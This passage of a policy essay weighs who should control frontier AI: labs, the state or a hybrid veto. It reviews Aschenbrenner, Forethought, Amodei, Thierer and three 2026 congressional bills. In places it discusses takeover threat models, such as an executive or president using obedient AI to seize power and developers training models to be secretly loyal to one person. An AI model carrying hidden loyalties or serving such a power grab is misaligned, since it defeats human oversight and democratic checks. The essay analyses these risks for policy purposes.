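The golden share would let officials block the lab from releasing a model they considered dangerous. Under Bostrom's proposal, they could do this only if Congress had first passed a licensing law, which the United States still lacks.

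Bostrom's proposal would be less useful to a government that wanted to use an AI model itself. With several AGI companies, the Pentagon could try another supplier, as it did in 2026. In the single-company version, the government might have helped the company overtake or absorb its competitors and promised never to seize it. If the company then refused a military use, the president would have to accept the refusal or break the promise.

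## Arguments over whether the state or the labs should decide

Under Bostrom's model, a president might have to accept a lab's refusal to supply AGI for a military use. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks no president would accept this, and that none should. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the government will take charge of superintelligence whether people like it or not, and he describes this prediction as his main claim. He also argues that the government should take charge, and that argument must hold independently of the forecast. The argument has roughly five premises, which support different amounts of state control even if all of them are true.

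| Premise | What it most directly supports |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would bring decisive military power | State authority over military deployment |
| Such power belongs under an elected government | State authority over deployment, and a way to dismiss whoever is in charge |
| Only a state can protect the weights | Security assistance, and perhaps a power to stop runs at insecure sites |
| Commercial rivalry pushes labs past safety limits | A power to delay every lab's training runs |
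| Ordinary regulation is too slow | Somebody who can decide quickly about training and deployment |

### Military power and elected government

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. He imagines drone swarms stealthy enough to destroy the country's nuclear deterrent before anyone could use it. Building the drones would take time, so the military balance might shift more slowly than he expects, although superintelligence could presumably speed up factories too.

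If he is right, the government needs to decide how the military uses the model and to prevent anyone else from using it as a weapon. It has similar authority over bombers, but it doesn't decide when Boeing starts designing one. The military premise supports government control over training only if a finished model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because stopping the training run would then be the last safe chance to intervene.

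Aschenbrenner's argument for elected government starts with the risk that a lab's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the state. He adds in a footnote that the executive would not need the lab's employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the government more because courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained it for a very long time. He points out that the American military could already seize power, and nobody tries to prevent that by giving private companies nuclear arsenals.

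This is a good argument about today's government, but generals can restrain a president only because the president needs them. If AI can replace a lab's staff, it can probably also replace many soldiers and officials. If a general would refuse an order, the president might give it to a model that obeys. The footnote about chief executives therefore applies to presidents too. Elected control over deployment still looks better than control by a chief executive whom voters cannot remove, but it would need safeguards that keep working when the government needs fewer people.

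The same worry gives the state some interest in how models are trained, because a developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person. Inspectors might be able to detect this without running the lab.

### Security

Aschenbrenner says that, in some sense, the need for security alone makes a government project necessary. He doubts that the labs are on course to keep superintelligence from North Korea, let alone China. But he mostly asks for help, in the form of vetting, constant monitoring, cooperation from the intelligence agencies, and guards for the data centers. Officials could provide all of this and still let the lab decide what to train. They would also need some way to make a careless lab comply, such as a narrow veto that let them stop training at a site that failed an inspection.

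Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the government could provide or require strong security at several labs without first merging them. A merger would leave fewer systems to defend, but it might attract earlier and more serious attacks.

Suppose each of three labs has an independent 10 percent chance of losing its weights to spies in a given year. The chance that at least one lab loses them is about 27 percent. A merged project with the same defenses would have a 10 percent chance. Its importance might attract more attacks, but they would have to nearly triple the risk before the merged project did worse than the three labs. On these invented numbers, Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger. But a thief who broke into the merged project would always get the best American model, while one who broke into a separate lab might get only the second or third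 best.

Forethought guesses that a merger would do more to protect model weights from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has the resources to try harder. That weakens the security case for state command, since Aschenbrenner worries most about China.

### Rivalry and speed

Commercial rivalry is the best argument for giving the state authority over training. Aschenbrenner expects competition to keep labs from pausing during the most dangerous period, and he expects at least some of them to neglect safety. A lab that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals. A government with the power to delay every lab at once would solve this problem without having to own any of them.

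Amodei agrees that competition can cause a race to the bottom but thinks it can also cause a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Forethought adds that competitors have reasons to scrutinize one another's models. These effects may well be real, but Amodei is also asking Congress for speed limits, which suggests he does not expect the effects of competition to be enough.

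A government also faces competition. Forethought points out that a country that centralized AI development to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down, even with a larger lead. Competition among the labs is therefore a reason to prefer state command only if China puts less pressure on the US government than the labs put on one another.

Aschenbrenner concedes that ordinary regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expects a year in which the situation changes every week. Amodei is also pessimistic about the speed of politics. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello.

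This is a little odd as an argument for putting the government in command. In Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb, a federal committee gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research after months of waiting, then ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable. His more encouraging example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks. That shows a frightened government can spend quickly, but it is weaker evidence that officials could interpret ambiguous safety results quickly, and a chief executive could certainly decide in an afternoon.

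So the need for speed is a reason to give someone emergency powers, but the argument that this person should be a public official has to rest on the other premises. Congress could also take its usual time to write a law that lets an official act quickly.

### Would one project concentrate too much power?

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power in several ways. No other Western lab would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. With no competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside would have much weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the president than any of several labs could, partly because the president would have limited time to divide among them. These conditions would make it easier for a small group to seize power, or to give the models secret loyalties without anyone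 noticing.

One reply is that a few labs might become dangerously powerful anyway, and Forethought accepts that this would weaken the objection. Another is that Congress could design the project well, by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media.

Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A company sells its best model because it would otherwise lose customers, but a monopoly shares its model only while policy requires it, and a project with enough power could ignore the policy. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision strengthens this worry, because a president can probably dismiss the members of any board with binding authority over the project.

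Forethought concludes that centralization is probably bad on balance, but it calls the question very unclear and warns against being confident that centralization would be good. It objects mainly to having a single project. By this reasoning, a president with a veto over four competing labs would still pose some danger, but much less than a president in command of one.

### Would a declared project provoke China?

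In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the military premise counts against a national project. If superintelligence would give one country decisive power over all the others, a rival that saw itself losing the race would have a strong reason to attack before the race ended. The winner would also risk losing control of the technology or losing its own democracy. They conclude that the two rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does.

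The table gives invented values for the United States, where higher is better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 1 |

The United States does best by matching China's choice, whether that is to race or to hold back. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the United States thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. But if winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the United States would do better by racing whatever China did, and the situation would be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Much of Katzke and Futerman's disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about the value of winning alone. They think that even the winner of a race would be in great danger, while he thinks a clear lead would give the United States time to deal with the danger.

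Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a related objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think a Manhattan Project for AGI wrongly assumes that China would not interfere. They expect states to sabotage any project that seems close to dominance, a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies and finally bomb data centers. Schmidt also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had asked for several federal AGI programs only two months earlier.

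Aschenbrenner answers that China will notice AGI and try to build it regardless of what Washington calls its own effort. He has a point about sabotage, because a rival that feared superintelligence would have the same reason to attack a private data center as a public one. But a declared project would signal more clearly to Beijing that the American government wants the lead for military reasons, and Forethought thinks China might respond by merging its own labs or even blockading Taiwan. The objection is therefore strongest against announcing a race, weaker against state command, and hardly applies to a state power to stop training. That power might even help reassure China, because without it Washington could not promise to halt American labs.

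### Does the nuclear analogy mislead?

Aschenbrenner often compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons, and so do officials. Gibbons, who criticizes the comparison, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

Gibbons argues that a nuclear weapon kills directly after one decision, while a released model does harm later, when people misuse it. She cites two other experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. A chain of command built around a launch order would therefore cover a military's use of AI much better than ordinary access by millions of customers.

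She does think the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. That warning applies to leaving releases to chief executives, but it also applies to American nuclear command, because the president alone can order a launch. A government that copied this system for AI would replace several powerful individuals with one. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, members of Congress have tried to limit it for first use, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide.

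Aschenbrenner uses the analogy mainly to argue that private companies should not own the most powerful weapons, and he expects civilian uses to return to the market later. That argument can hold despite the differences Gibbons describes, but it does not establish how many people in the government should have to agree.

### Competition and liberty

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" forms such as public shareholdings. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try different ones, whereas if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also argues, from the history of government control over communications technology, that government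 control of AI would threaten speech and freedom more generally.

Aschenbrenner is also sympathetic to private enterprise, and writes that he applied the usual case for it to AGI until he joined a lab. He might reply that the market Thierer wants to protect will have shrunk to two or three leading companies by then. Competition also does little for people who never chose to buy the product, such as the victims of a biological weapon that a model helped someone make.

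The concern about speech is harder to answer. If one government-controlled model did most of the country's writing and research, officials could influence what people read without banning anything. After Judge Lin's finding that the government illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, it is hard to assume that no administration would try. This is a serious objection to giving the state exclusive authority over deployment. The objection is much weaker against a power to postpone a training run, because officials could use that power without changing a model's answers. They could still abuse it to punish a company they disliked.

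Thierer would prefer broad taxes or generally applicable regulation. This position leaves more room for compromise than the essay's title suggests, since a safety rule for all frontier labs is arguably generally applicable.

### Amodei's proposals for a government veto

Several people now want a compromise in which private labs train the models and the government can say no. Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely if they slow down at the most dangerous stage. His outline for legislation has five parts:

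- mandatory risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the labs
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- measures to pace frontier development more generally

The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own.

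The wait would matter more as AI got better at research. Suppose a lab needs 12 months of human-speed research to produce its next model, and its current model makes research twice as fast. The table shows how long the work would take after a new model arrived, with and without a three-month wait.

| Research speed with the new model | No wait | Three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times human speed | 3 months | 4.5 months |
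| 12 times human speed | 1 month | 3.5 months |

The rule makes the work take 1.5 times as long in the first row and 3.5 times as long in the second. A fixed wait would therefore slow gradual progress fairly little but slow an intelligence explosion a great deal, which seems to be the purpose.

A rule against recursive self-improvement would be hard to write into law. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether one would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Labs already use agents for this kind of work. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, considers it more practical to test a model before it helps build its successor, but asks who would set the standard and decide whether the model had met it.

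Amodei's outline would partly meet the training half of the IAPS test, because officials could stop a dangerous training run but could not order a run to begin. It fails the other half completely, because the company would keep the model and the government would not acquire it.

### The three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Some entries in the table are inferences.

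| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models? | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Who can block a release? | Government | Government; every advanced model needs approval | Commerce secretary |
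| Who can stop a run? | Company, unless the power to block models extends to training | Company, with the same exception | Company or government |
| Who holds the weights? | Company | Company | Company |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original version in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, which, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place. State regulators would therefore still matter. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its frontier AI law will affect policy across the country and abroad.

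Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require a lab to get a license before releasing a model, but the lab could still use an unlicensed model internally for months.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. Evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a lab to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew, or how much it put into developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

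In the delay case, a growth limit might delay the lab without an emergency. If the center let a lab's effective compute grow fourfold a year, the lab could double it every six months. A lab that wanted to double it only three months after its last model would have to wait another three months.

However, most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, the growth limits would take effect in September 2028, around the time Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to begin. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Jacobs describes these as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A lab could argue that the danger from an unfinished model with ambiguous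 test results was neither serious nor immediate.

None of the bills meets the IAPS test. The SAFE AI Act comes closest on training, but like Amodei's outline, it would only let officials stop or slow a run. None of the bills would give the government a copy of the model to use as it liked. In the deployment case, officials could block a release they opposed, but if the Pentagon wanted a use that the lab refused, these bills would leave it in the same position as it was in with Anthropic in 2026.

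A veto could also be political. The president can fire the commerce secretary, so a president could hurry a friendly company's model through and find fault with a critic's. Jacobs's office promises the labs due process, but a company that won its case after six months would still have lost its lead.

Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will control both houses after that, which should help, but Trump could veto whatever they pass.

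### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they should restrain, often by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

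The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already has evaluators inside the company and already waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a rival with neither. A general slowdown also tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Anthropic is near the top.

On the other hand, having to wait before using a much stronger model would most disadvantage whichever lab had the strongest one. Congress could also exempt small companies. The original FRONTIER Act would have varied its requirements by developer size and focused on the largest. A rule can also help Anthropic while reducing the risk of catastrophe, so critics would still need to show that the rule itself was bad. Regulatory capture seems more likely to come later, through regulators who depend entirely on the labs to explain the technology.

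### Authority without information

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organizations. It had detected the campaign in September and spent about ten days investigating the extent while banning accounts and notifying victims and the authorities. Anthropic seems to have acted responsibly, but it had the logs and decided what to look for. Some outside security researchers complained that its public report contained too little technical evidence for them to check its claims. An official with full legal power to shut Claude down would have had little reason to use that power until Anthropic told the authorities about the attacks.

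The same thing happened with a more general danger in 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Thierer notes that new calls for nationalization followed. The company's own assessment alarmed people, and a company that interpreted the same results differently could have reassured them instead. A lab that describes its own risks therefore has some influence over how officials use their authority, even if it is honest.

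Evaluators inside the labs would help. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of the testing organization METR access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. However, they are there at Anthropic's invitation and work for a nonprofit, not for the officials who might need to issue an order. The SAFE AI Act would replace or supplement them with government evaluators, who would probably learn more than officials do now, provided the government could hire people who understood what they saw and would not leave for a job at the lab.

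The law can also determine which side is at a disadvantage when information is missing. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, a lab that could not show its model was safe would presumably get no approval, so it would have a reason to produce the evidence. With an emergency order, by contrast, the commerce secretary would have to establish that a model was dangerous, probably with records from the lab's own servers, and the lab could keep training while the secretary looked for them.
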